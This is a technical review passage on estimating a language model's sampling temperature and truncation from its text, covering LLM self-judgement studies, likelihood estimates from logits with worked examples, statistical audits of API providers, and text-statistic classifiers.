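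The prompt may matter as much as the length. Pesut's example prompt is "Write me a story", with no change of style or topic, so the stories differed mostly because of the sampler. Song and colleagues deliberately added differences unrelated to the sampler. Pesut's test therefore could not show whether GPT-4 would have called a low-temperature story HIGH if the user had asked for a crazy one. It also had no outside readers, so neither check has yet been applied to the positive result.

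The scoring could also have hidden some sensitivity to temperature. For example, a judge might rate how odd a sentence is, giving 2 points to a factual one, 3 to a neutral one and 8 to a crazy one, then add a point if the temperature was high and answer HIGH if the total is above 5. The extra point never changes the answer, so the judge scores exactly 50% even though its ratings always reflect the temperature. It would get every pair right if it compared pairs of sentences written to the same request. Pesut's numerical guesses and pair ordering can detect small differences like this that a single HIGH or LOW answer misses.

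Temperature range is a less convincing explanation because Study 2 included temperatures above 1.5, where GPT-4 very often lost coherence and the answer should have been obvious. However, newer models may vary less across the range, as Gemini Pro 1.5 did compared with Gemini Pro 1.0.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A useful first experiment would have one model write both single sentences and full stories, some to a fixed prompt and some to prompts in mixed styles. It would score the temperature judgements using pairwise comparisons as well as labels. If accuracy rose with length under the fixed prompt but fell sharply under the mixed ones, then text length and misleading prompts would both affect accuracy.

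### Other comparisons between a model and outsiders

No one seems to have directly replicated either study or published a reply reanalysing the data. But researchers have made the same kind of comparison on other tasks, and on some of them the model did have an advantage.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained other models to predict the same behaviour. Llama 3 70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan point out that effects of this kind were small and held only for short tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* (ICLR 2026) also reports that frontier models outperform their peers at predicting their own behaviour. Comparing a model with outsiders can therefore reveal an advantage for self-prediction, so the method does not automatically produce a tie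 like the one over temperature.

The tasks differ because a model's behavior depends on its own parameters, which it uses every time it computes an answer, while its temperature is a setting in a separate program. A model could therefore know its own tendencies well and still have no advantage in judging how someone had set the sampler.

Lederman and Mahowald, two of the four researchers behind the temperature studies, have since reported a positive finding about introspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they repeated an experiment in which researchers insert the internal pattern for a concept into a model's computation and ask whether it notices anything. Large open models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably name the concept. The insertion changes the network's own activity, whereas a change of temperature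 affects the network only through the tokens that the sampler picks. Models' failure to judge their own temperature is therefore weak evidence about introspection in general.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* tested whether models can control their internal states without relying on clues in the text. Four open-weight models had to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. They were not told that the score measured a feature of their internal activity, such as how positive the sentence registered as being. Because the words stayed the same, a model could not raise the score by writing something more cheerful. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. A model might be able to detect a state that it can't change, but fixing the sentence is a way to stop a model from succeeding through the text alone.

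*Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a technique that could be applied directly to temperature judgements. The researchers tested whether a model's own internal activity predicted the correctness of its answers better than another model's internal activity did. They suspected that widespread agreement between models was hiding an advantage for the model's own activity, so they looked only at questions on which the models' predictions conflicted. On those questions, the model's own activity was the better predictor for factual questions but not for mathematical ones.

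Agreement is likely to be a problem with temperature too, since judges that all follow the requested style will mostly give the same answers. Suppose the author and an outsider judge 324 sentences and disagree on 40. One of the two must be right on each of those 40, and the author is right on 28. The author's overall accuracy is higher by only 16 sentences, or 5 percentage points, which would be easy to dismiss as noise when comparing two totals. But if the judges were equally good, a split of 28 to 12 or wider, in either direction, would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. A tester should therefore keep every judge's answer to every sentence, because overall accuracies do not show where the judges disagreed.

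## Estimating temperature from a text with the model's own probabilities

The judges in the elephant experiments read a text for its wording. A reader who can run the model that wrote the text can do better by feeding the prompt and the text back through the network, recovering the logits at every position, and calculating the temperature that makes the chosen tokens most probable. This temperature is called the likelihood estimate. Computing it takes only one pass over the text, because the network already has all the tokens and can process every position at once.

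The calculation also handles prompts like those that misled the models in Song and colleagues' study, because it measures how unlikely each sampled token was given everything before it, including the request. If the prompt asks for a crazy sentence about murlocs, the network gives odd words higher probabilities from the start, so their appearance hardly raises the estimate.

### Matching observed logits to expected ones

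At each position in the text, the reader knows u_obs, the logit of the token that the sampler drew, and u_j, the logit of every token j in the vocabulary. At temperature T, the logarithm of the text's probability is

L(T) = Σ [u_obs/T − log Σ exp(u_j/T)]

where the outer sum runs over positions and the inner one over the vocabulary. L(T) is highest where its slope is zero, and the slope is

dL/dT = (1/T²) Σ [E(u) − u_obs]

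Here E(u) is the expected logit, the average of all the logits at that position weighted by their tokens' probabilities at temperature T. The slope is zero when the two terms in the brackets have the same total. The likelihood estimate is therefore the temperature at which the average observed logit equals the average expected logit, as Nikolay Mikhaylovskiy shows in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*. Since the expected logit falls steadily as T rises, at most one temperature satisfies the equation, and a standard root-finding program can find it.

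If 100 draws from the three-token vocabulary, in which A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and 0, give 80 As, 15 Bs and 5 Cs, the average observed logit is (80 × 2 + 15 × 1 + 5 × 0)/100 = 1.75. The expected logit is 1.58 at T = 1 and 1.85 at T = 0.5, so the estimate lies between these two temperatures. Setting the expected logit equal to 1.75 and writing x for exp(1/T) gives x² − 3x − 7 = 0, whose positive solution is 4.54. T is then 1/ln 4.54, or about 0.66. At that temperature, 100 draws would on average give 79 As, 17 Bs and 4 Cs, which is close to the actual counts.

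*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies for detecting providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, states the same condition in terms of surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. At the likelihood estimate, the total surprisal of the observed tokens equals the total expected under the model's own probabilities. Predictable text has low surprisal, but its expected surprisal is also low, so predictability alone does not lower the estimate.

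The reader can compute the logits from downloaded weights or, where a provider still returns log-probabilities, use those instead. At any one position the two differ only by a constant, which cancels out of the equation. The reader needs log-probabilities calculated at T = 1, because ones that already included the sampling temperature would give an estimate of about 1 for every text. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically calculate them at T = 1 whatever temperature the sampler used.

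Some interfaces list only the most likely tokens at each position, for example the top 20. The reader can skip positions where the drawn token isn't listed and calculate the expected logit over the listed tokens alone. This loses the evidence from the unlisted tokens but doesn't bias the estimate.

A missing prompt is a more serious problem. Without the request for a crazy sentence, the network would assign low probabilities to the odd words, and the temperature estimate would be too high.

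### How many tokens a good estimate needs

The average observed logit varies by chance from one text to the next. Its standard error is √(V/N), where N is the number of tokens and V is the variance of the logits under the probabilities at temperature T. A small change in T moves the expected logit by V/T² times as much. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the approximate standard error of the estimate:

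SE(T) ≈ T²/√(N × V)

In the three-token example, V is 0.16 at T = 0.5, 0.42 at T = 1 and 0.59 at T = 2, which gives these standard errors:

| Tokens | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 1.16 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true value. At T = 1, that range is about 0.3 to 1.7 for 20 tokens, 0.8 to 1.2 for 200, and 0.93 to 1.07 for 2,000. Even a reader who used every logit correctly therefore could not reliably distinguish T = 0.5 from T = 1.5 using a text the length of one elephant sentence. High temperatures are harder to measure because the same increase in temperature changes the odds less. The odds of A against B fall from 2.7 to 1.9 between T = 1 and T = 1.5, but only from 1.65 to 1.49 between T = 2 and T = 2.5.

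The same formula applies to thermometers. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) points out that the tempered softmax has the form of the Boltzmann distribution, with the negative logit in place of energy. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probabilities of a physical system's states at a given temperature. The match holds for each token given the text before it, not for the text as a whole. *Quantum Fisher Information for Entropy of Gibbs States* (2026) explains that the information one physical measurement carries about 1/T equals the variance of the energy, which corresponds to V here.

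The number of draws needed to tell two temperatures apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between their values of 1/T, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), another study of substituted models. In the three-token example, it would take about 1,100 tokens to put T = 1 and T = 1.1 two standard errors apart, and about 4,200 for T = 1 and T = 1.05.

In real models, the variance V differs between models and from one position to the next. A position with two equally likely tokens has a V of zero and provides no evidence about temperature, because the odds stay even at every temperature. With only two tokens, V peaks at about 0.44 when one has a probability of about 92%, and falls to 0.05 when one has 99.9%. A long tail of unlikely tokens can make a position much more informative. If one token has a probability of 90% and a thousand others share the remaining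 10% equally, V is about 7.5, and 200 such positions would give a standard error of 0.03.

Measurements by Karvonen and colleagues put a rough limit on the precision for two models. In text generated at T = 1 with top-p = 0.95 and top-k = 50, the standard deviation of the surprisal from token to token was about 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.59 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. At T = 1 the logits and surprisals at a position have the same variance, but the measured spread also includes differences between positions, so the average V can't exceed the squares of these figures. For 200 tokens, the standard error would therefore be at least 0.08 for the Llama model and 0.12 for the Qwen model, ignoring any evidence from which tokens the truncation removed. A reader with the logits can calculate V for the text directly.

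GPT-4's guesses at the temperatures of its own stories had a correlation of 0.62 with the true temperatures, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. A likelihood estimate with a standard error of 0.1 on each story would have a correlation of about 0.94 over the same range.

### Why the estimate fails near zero

At T = 0.1, token B in the example has a probability of about 0.00005, so 99% of 200-token texts would consist entirely of As. The average observed logit in such a text is 2, the highest possible, and the expected logit reaches 2 only at T = 0. The likelihood estimate is therefore zero, as it would be if the true temperature were 0.05 or 0.01. Physical thermometers have a similar limit. *Tight bound on finite-resolution quantum thermometry at low temperatures* (2020) derives it from the fact that a system's energy stops fluctuating as it approaches absolute zero.

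The standard error reveals this problem only if the reader calculates it at a plausible temperature above zero. For 200 tokens, it is 0.03 at T = 0.2, but it rises to 0.1 at T = 0.1 (as large as the temperature itself) and to nearly 4 at T = 0.05.

The reader can still reasonably conclude from such a text that the temperature was below about 0.24, though not that it was 0. At T = 0.24, the chance of drawing 200 As in a row is about 5%, and it is lower at any higher temperature.

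### What truncation does to the estimate

A single token can rule out a truncation setting. The five Cs in the worked example could not have appeared under top-k = 2, because the sampler would have removed C before every draw. Top-p = 0.9 is also impossible at the estimated temperature of 0.66, because A and B together have a probability of 0.96 and the sampler would again have removed C. That top-p setting would be possible at T = 2 if the sampler applied the temperature before top-p, so the reader has to test each combination of temperature, top-p and order of application.

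The absence of a token is weaker evidence. At T = 1 without truncation, C would be missing from 20 draws about 15% of the time, and from 50 draws less than 1% of the time.

Ignoring truncation makes the estimate too low, because the reader attributes the missing tokens to a low temperature. If the sampler used top-k = 2 and the reader assumed no truncation, a very long text from the three-token model would give these estimates:

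| True temperature | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.90 |

More text doesn't help, since the error comes from the wrong assumption. The reader can correct it by calculating the expected logit over only the tokens that the sampler kept. With C excluded, the equation gives the true temperature in all three cases. If the truncation setting is unknown, the reader can repeat the calculation for a range of settings, discard those inconsistent with the text, and compare the likelihoods of the rest.

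The rule about a single token holds only if the reader's logits match the sampler's exactly, which they rarely do. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences can push a borderline token across the cut-off. In Karvonen and colleagues' data, even Llama runs with the correct settings had about 4 tokens in 10,000 outside the set that the reader calculated. The rate was higher for Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 11 or 12 in 10,000, when the hardware setup differed. One stray token in a few thousand is therefore weak evidence against a setting, but several in a few hundred would be hard to explain by rounding.

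### Testing the method on generated text

Mikhaylovskiy tested the likelihood estimate on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi, Granite and DeepSeek families. Each model wrote ten texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperatures, from 0.001 to 2.401 in steps of 0.1. Every text started from a single random token, so there was no missing prompt to affect the estimate. Mikhaylovskiy reports using no top-k, top-p or other decoding rule.

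For most models, estimates from the model's own text were close to the true temperature in the middle of the range, but every model showed systematic errors at both ends. At low temperatures, different settings had produced the same text, as described above. Mikhaylovskiy suggests that regularisation, which adds an assumption about which temperatures are plausible, might help. It would make the estimates more sensible, but where different temperatures had produced identical text, the choice between them would depend entirely on that assumption.

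Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation for the errors at high temperatures. The standard error grows with T, so large random errors would be unsurprising there, but they should not form a systematic pattern. Hidden truncation may be the cause. The Transformers library, which ran the models, has long applied top-k = 50 unless the user turns it off, and the table above shows that overlooked truncation causes the largest errors at high temperatures. If that default had stayed on, the estimates would fall below the true values as the temperature rose. Generating a few texts with truncation disabled would show whether this happened.

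### When a different model reads the text

A reader who doesn't have the model that wrote the text can use another model's logits, but the estimated temperature is then relative to that model. For example, if the original model gives three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0 and samples at T = 1, and the reader's model gives the same tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0, the two models' probabilities match only when the reader's model is set to T = 2. The estimate is therefore twice the true temperature.

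The DeepSeek distills, smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model, consistently overestimated the temperature of other models' texts. Mikhaylovskiy attributes this to the narrower probability distributions of fine-tuned models, especially reasoning models. Base models, which are not fine-tuned, never showed this pattern.

Within the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, a similar model estimated the temperature about as well as the model that wrote the text. Qwen3-8B, for example, did well on Qwen3-4B's texts. When a DeepSeek distill of Qwen3-8B read texts by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the estimates followed an S-shaped curve. For some pairs, often those with a Gemma or Phi model, the estimates had little or no correlation with the true temperature, as when Gemma 3 1B read Qwen3-14B's texts.

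Larger models estimated temperature slightly more accurately than smaller ones, and base models slightly more accurately than fine-tuned ones overall. However, fine-tuned models were more accurate on text from other fine-tuned models. The base version of Qwen3-14B was the most accurate.

A tester who can set the writing model's temperature can correct a consistent error in the estimates. For example, if a hosted model accepts a temperature setting but returns no log-probabilities, the tester can generate texts from it at known temperatures, estimate each text's temperature with an open model, and plot the estimates against the true values. The tester can then use that curve to correct the estimate for a new text. This works if the open model consistently estimates a temperature of 1 as 2, but not if its estimates are uncorrelated with the true temperatures. The prompts should be similar throughout.

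### Human writing has a temperature near 1

The calculation doesn't require that a sampler produced the text at all. Mikhaylovskiy used the base version of Qwen3-14B to read 300 texts from each of nine collections written mostly by people. The average estimates were:

| Collection | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Conversations used to train assistants | 1.01 | 0.06 |
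| Poetry | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| IMDB film reviews | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| Wikipedia articles | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| School maths problems | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| Jokes | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| News | 1.10 | 0.07 |

Human text should give an estimate near 1 under a well-trained model, because training adjusts the model's probabilities at T = 1 to match human text as closely as possible. A temperature estimate is therefore a poor way to distinguish people from models, since an essay the model writes at T = 1 should also give about 1.

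Mikhaylovskiy takes the gap between jokes and code as a sign that creativity needs a flatter distribution and syntax a sharper one, but the rest of the table doesn't fit this well. News and school maths problems have almost the same estimate as jokes, and poetry is lower than all three. The estimates more likely show where this model is slightly overconfident or underconfident. For instance, if it had memorised some of the code during training, the code would be more predictable than the model's probabilities imply, and the estimate would fall below 1.

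### Checking a claimed temperature

Often the reader wants to check whether a text was sampled at a particular temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested T = 0.5 from every model it studied. For one model, Kimi K2.5, the developer's documentation lists the temperature as fixed, and the gateway that relayed the requests did not report the value it applied.

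With the logits, a claimed temperature is simple to check. If the 100 draws in the worked example had come from T = 1, the expected average logit would be 1.58, with a standard error of 0.065. The observed average of 1.75 is 2.7 standard errors higher, and a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance at T = 1 less than 1% of the time.

A reader who also knows the random seed can run a much stricter check. Karvonen and colleagues call their version Token-DiFR. It relies on a sampler that adds noise, multiplied by T, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The reader uses the seed to regenerate the noise, finds the token that should have been picked at each position, and compares it with the token in the text. The score for a position is zero if the two match, and otherwise the gap between their totals, up to a fixed maximum. A token that the claimed truncation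 would have removed gets the maximum. The reader averages the scores over many tokens.

Suppose a provider claims T = 1 but uses T = 1.1, and at one position the noise is 0.20 for A and 1.15 for B, with C far behind:

| | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, T = 1.1 | 2 + 0.22 = 2.22 | 1 + 1.27 = 2.27 | B |
| Reader, T = 1 | 2 + 0.20 = 2.20 | 1 + 1.15 = 2.15 | A |

The text contains B where the reader expected A, and the score is 0.05. A small temperature error causes few such mismatches in the replay, because the provider and the reader disagree only when the noise for B exceeds the noise for A by between 0.91 and 1. With only A and B, that happens at about 1.8% of positions, and the score is never above 0.1.

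### The results for T = 1.1

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with claimed settings of T = 1, top-p = 0.95 and top-k = 50, then changed one setting at a time. The table shows three statistics for Llama 3.1 8B. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the tokens under the claimed settings, and a stray token is one that those settings would have removed.

| Actual settings | Cross-entropy | Tokens matching the replay | Stray tokens per 10,000 |
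|---|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 0.50 | 99% | 4 |
| T = 1.1 | 0.62 | 97% | 85 |
| Top-p = 0.85 | 0.37 | 97% | 0 |
| Model compressed to 4 bits | 0.56 | 92% | 92 |
| Wrong seed | 0.51 | 76% | 4 |

Even with the wrong seed, 76% of the tokens match, because at most positions one token is so likely that the sampler picks it regardless of the noise. All the evidence about the sampler comes from the remaining positions.

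For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, Token-DiFR detected every change in the study almost perfectly within a few thousand tokens, including T = 1.1. Detecting T = 1.1 was harder for Qwen3-30B-A3B when Karvonen and colleagues counted runs on different graphics processors as acceptable, because rounding differences between those runs hid the small mismatches from T = 1.1. With 10,000 tokens, Token-DiFR gave a T = 1.1 batch a higher score than an acceptable batch only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 1% or lower, it did no better than chance. When the reader used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were again enough to detect T = 1.1 almost perfectly.

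Cross-entropy, which needs no seed, detected T = 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Counting stray tokens might also have worked, since the model produced about 40 per 10,000 at T = 1.1 and at most 12 per 10,000 in the runs that counted as acceptable.

The jump from 4 to 85 stray tokens when T was raised to 1.1 suggests that the software applied the temperature before top-p, which lets more tokens through at a higher temperature. If it had truncated first and applied the temperature last, as in the published algorithm, raising T would have left the set of permitted tokens unchanged.

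### Tests that need no seed

Many providers don't accept a seed or don't disclose how their sampler uses it, so most checks have to work without one. Cross-entropy is the simplest, but different causes can raise it. In the table above, compressing the model raises it about half as much as T = 1.1 does. A provider could therefore compress the model to save money and lower the temperature to hide the change. Karvonen and colleagues simulated this on Llama 3.1 8B, and detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

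Cross-entropy also depends on the text's content. A list of consecutive numbers has lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones, even if the sampler is working correctly for both. The likelihood estimate largely avoids this problem by comparing each token's surprisal with the amount expected at that position. But like cross-entropy, it can't distinguish compression from a temperature change, because it assumes that the reader's logits are correct.

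Other tests compare whole responses. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect responses to the same prompts from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. Their preferred test counts how often two responses have the same token at the same position. In the three-token example, two draws at T = 1 agree 51% of the time, two draws at T = 0.5 agree 77% of the time, and two draws, one at each temperature, agree 61% of the time. The test statistic is 0.51 + 0.77 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.06. It would be zero if the settings were the same, because all three figures would be equal.

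With 25 prompts and an average of ten 50-token responses to each, this test distinguished T = 1 from T = 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97% of the time on three models. Those gaps of 0.5 are much larger than the 0.1 in the Token-DiFR experiment. The test doesn't need logits from either side, but it can only detect a difference, not identify its cause. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services in 2024, requesting T = 1 from each, and every Llama model that Perplexity served failed. Perplexity's responses were less varied than they should have been, which a lower temperature could explain.

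*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires only one response per prompt from the provider. For each prompt, the reader generates 100 responses with a trusted copy of the model, scores all 101 by how far down the model's ranking their tokens tend to be, and finds where the provider's response falls among the 100. If the settings match, every position is equally likely, so the positions should be spread evenly over many prompts. At a higher temperature, the provider's model would pick lower-ranked tokens more often, and its responses would cluster at one end. Zhu and colleagues compared various temperatures and top-p values with a default of T = 0.5 and no truncation, and their test detected the differences more often than the Gao test did.

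Both tests treat any difference in settings as a failure. That suits someone checking a temperature, but not someone who only wants to know whether the provider is running the right model. *API-TAIL* is designed for the second purpose. It fits a single temperature to a whole batch of responses, then counts the responses that are still far too surprising. In simulated audits of 200 requests, where the provider substituted another model 10% of the time, it detected the substitution in at least 69% of audits for 13 of the 16 combinations of model and request type. Adapted versions of the Gao and Zhu tests, adjusted to tolerate ordinary differences in temperature, truncation and other settings, detected none of these substitutions in the cases where the researchers compared the methods.

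API-TAIL fits an "effective" temperature, which may differ from the provider's setting because hidden system prompts, truncation and penalties for repeating words all shift the fitted value. Earlier work by the same team found that one developer's own service applied a repetition penalty of about 1.5. Ignoring that penalty when estimating temperature from the service's text could give the wrong answer, even with the right model and prompt.

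## Recognising decoding settings from the text alone

The likelihood estimate needs logits from the model that wrote the text, or at least from a similar one. A reader who has only the text can still estimate the settings in two ways. One is to train a classifier on texts generated at known settings and use it to label a new text. The other is to collect several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ, since a higher temperature should make them more varied. The second method requires no training, but it can't be used on a single text, and the reader needs comparison answers at known temperatures to convert the measured variation into a temperature.

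### Telling top-p and top-k values apart

The classifier approach goes back to Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*. They used Grover, a model that generates news articles, and a collection of about 90,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each setting, they generated as many articles as the collection contained, from the same originals, so the classifiers could not identify the setting from the topics. The classifiers received up to 500 tokens of each article and selected from a short list of top-p or top-k values.

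| Values to tell apart | Chance | Simplest classifier | Best classifier | Best result's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 33.3% | 55.2% | 55.4% | +66% |
| p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 33.3% | 69.2% | 70.2% | +111% |
| Five p values, 0.75 to 0.95 | 20% | 55.9% | 59.7% | +199% |
| k = 10, 20, 30 | 33.3% | 54.5% | 56.1% | +68% |
| k = 10, 30, 50 | 33.3% | 62.8% | 63.9% | +92% |
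| Five k values, 10 to 50 | 20% | 38.4% | 40.5% | +102% |

The last column is recalculated from the accuracies because the paper's figure for the five k values, +21%, is wrong. The paper has a similar error in a second set of tests, which added human articles as an extra class. For one six-class task, it reports a gain of 6% over chance, using 33% as the chance accuracy. Chance was 17%, so the gain was 111%.

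Percentage gains over chance also make results look better on tasks with more classes, since a perfect score would be a gain of 400% from a chance level of 20% but only 200% from 33.3%. The best classifiers covered 55% of the distance from chance to a perfect score for the three widely spaced p values, 50% for the five p values and only 26% for the five k values. Neighbouring k values are probably hard to separate because the tokens ranked 41st to 50th have little probability at most positions, so removing them changes few words.

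The simplest classifier represents each word as a learned list of numbers and averages these lists, ignoring word order. It came within four percentage points of the best result on every task in the table. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, did little better, so most of the evidence must lie in which words appear and how often.

Suppose rare words make up 5% of an article at p = 0.95 and 3% at p = 0.85. A 500-word article would then contain about 25 rare words at the higher setting and 15 at the lower, and a reader who put the boundary at 20 would identify the setting correctly about 88% of the time. For a 20-word sentence, the best rule is to answer 0.95 if it contains any rare word, and this would be right only 59% of the time.

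Tay and colleagues did not vary the temperature. Their classifiers also had to pick from the listed values, so one trained on p from 0.75 to 0.95 would assign one of those values to an article written at p = 0.5. Data for such a classifier should cover a wide range of settings, with the same prompts used at each one and some prompts reserved only for testing. A large drop in accuracy on the reserved prompts would mean the classifier had learned the topics it trained on.

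### What newer models add

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on a modern chat model. In the nearest study, *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida had Llama-3.2-3B answer 2,000 prompts under 37 settings. They trained classifiers to separate human from machine text, not to identify the setting, but how well a classifier trained on one setting worked on another shows which settings leave similar traces in the text.

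A classifier trained on temperatures below 1 was 95% accurate on other texts from that range and 94% accurate on texts with top-p truncation. It was only 63% accurate on temperatures above 1, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on temperatures above 1 was 95% accurate on high-temperature texts and 52% accurate on low-temperature ones. So a classifier could probably tell T = 0.7 from T = 1.2 easily, but might well confuse a low temperature with truncation.

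The vocabulary averages follow the same pattern. In the table, "run length" is the average number of words before the share of distinct words falls below 72%. The Zipf exponent measures how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest.

| Setting | Run length | Zipf exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 95 | 1.20 |
| T = 0.5 | 28 | 1.40 |
| Top-p = 0.5 | 29 | 1.39 |
| T = 0.7 | 39 | 1.29 |
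| Top-p = 0.7 | 37 | 1.31 |
| T = 0.9 | 70 | 1.19 |
| Top-p = 0.9 | 70 | 1.21 |
| T = 1 | 121 | 1.12 |
| T = 1.1 | 685 | 1.02 |
| T = 1.2 | 7,081 | 0.95 |

For this model, each temperature below 1 in the table gives nearly the same results on both measures as one of the top-p values, so neither measure is enough to distinguish the two settings.

A repetition penalty, which makes words already used less likely, can be mistaken for a high temperature. At a penalty of 1.3, the run length is 5,571, close to the figure for T = 1.2. The Zipf exponent distinguishes the two because it stays at 1.08 under the penalty but falls to 0.95 at the high temperature.

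Differences below T = 1 may be smaller in other models. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compared news articles that GPT-4o wrote at four temperatures. The measured features were very similar at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, while articles written at 1.2 tended to contain fewer numbers and names. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), the features that best separated Llama-3.1-8B's text from human text were much the same at T = 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and lexical diversity ranked first each time. This consistency helps with detecting AI text but may make the same features less useful for inferring temperature.

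### Word frequencies, loops and gibberish

In theory, the Zipf exponent of a model's text should fall as the sampling temperature rises. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the nth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/n^s, with s close to 1 in human languages. *Mirostat* (2020) shows that if a model's word probabilities follow this law, sampling at temperature T changes the exponent from s to s/T.

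In actual generated text, the exponent changes in the predicted direction but by much less. Given an exponent of 1.12 at T = 1, the formula predicts 2.24 at T = 0.5, but Dubois and colleagues' texts gave 1.40. The formula assumes that every word is drawn from the same fixed set of probabilities, whereas a sampler applies the temperature to a different set at each position. A rare name can be the most likely next word in its context, and a low temperature then makes it more common.

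Temperature's effect on text statistics was observed before chat models existed. *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018) found that text from LSTMs, an earlier type of network, had steeper word-frequency curves at low temperatures. Its vocabulary growth matched that of the original human text at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9.

Other word statistics rise and then fall as temperature increases, so one value can fit two temperatures. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf’s and Heaps’ Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, measured the ratio of new tokens in the second half of a text to new tokens in the first half. The ratio averaged 0.17 for human books. For most of the base models tested, it peaked near T = 1, because low-temperature texts stopped introducing new tokens and high-temperature gibberish mostly reused old ones. Fine-tuning Qwen models to follow instructions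 moved the peak to considerably higher temperatures, so the reader also has to know which model wrote the text. The texts were at least 24,000 tokens long, far longer than a typical chat answer.

Extremely low and high temperatures can be recognised by reading the text, without statistics. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, had two small models continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* at length. At T = 0.1, one of them fell into a loop about devouring a man, a whale and a ship. In both models, such loops stopped at about T = 0.8. At high temperatures, the text went from nonsense to gibberish as it continued. The end of a long text is therefore better evidence of temperature than its beginning, and a short answer may stop before loops or gibberish appear.

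### Why "creative" does not mean "high temperature"

The main evidence against inferring temperature from how creative a text seems, as a judge without statistics might, comes from *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* In that study, Llama 2-Chat 70B generated stories from the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures between 0.001 and 2. Each of 36 people read the model's most likely story, then rated five others on how well they held together and on how novel and typical they were compared with the first.

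Novelty rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale for each unit of temperature, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.17. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a judge who compared a story from T = 0.5 with one from T = 1.5 and attributed the more novel one to the higher temperature would be right about 57% of the time. GPT-4 scored 83% on the more widely spaced pairs of its own stories, so it was probably relying on something other than novelty.

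Later studies mostly also find that the link is weak or changes direction. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) reports that unusual word sequences keep increasing with temperature, but novelty that also takes quality into account rises and then falls, with a turning point that depends on the task. In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025), setting temperature and top-p to their maximum raised the creativity scores of two models and lowered those of two others. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 ideas generated at temperature 1.0 into 22 categories and 990 generated at 1.5 into 23. At 2.0, the ideas were often too garbled to sort.

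A judge that answers HIGH to creative text will therefore make mistakes even when no prompt has asked for creativity. Incoherence is a better sign, but truncation can hide it. The Llama 2 stories used top-k = 50, and readers generally found them easy to follow, with difficulty rising by only about a quarter of a point per unit of temperature. By contrast, in *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at T = 1.5 and found that 88% of the drawn tokens were outside the model's 200 most likely. Top-k = 50 would have excluded all of those tokens. Coherent text is therefore poor evidence of a low temperature unless the reader knows that truncation was off.

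### Comparing several answers to one prompt

Simone Bertolotto's LLM Thermometer (2025) is an open-source tool that estimates temperature from the similarity of a model's answers to the same prompt. According to Ecosyste.ms' *llm-thermometer* page, it uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the answers are. The example uses 32 answers to a prompt asking what technology will look like in 2050.

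Bertolotto answers "Probably yes" to the question of whether this can reveal the temperature. The project is a work in progress, and its description gives no accuracy figure. The description plots similarity at different temperatures for the example prompt, but this does not test the tool on answers whose temperature it hasn't been given.

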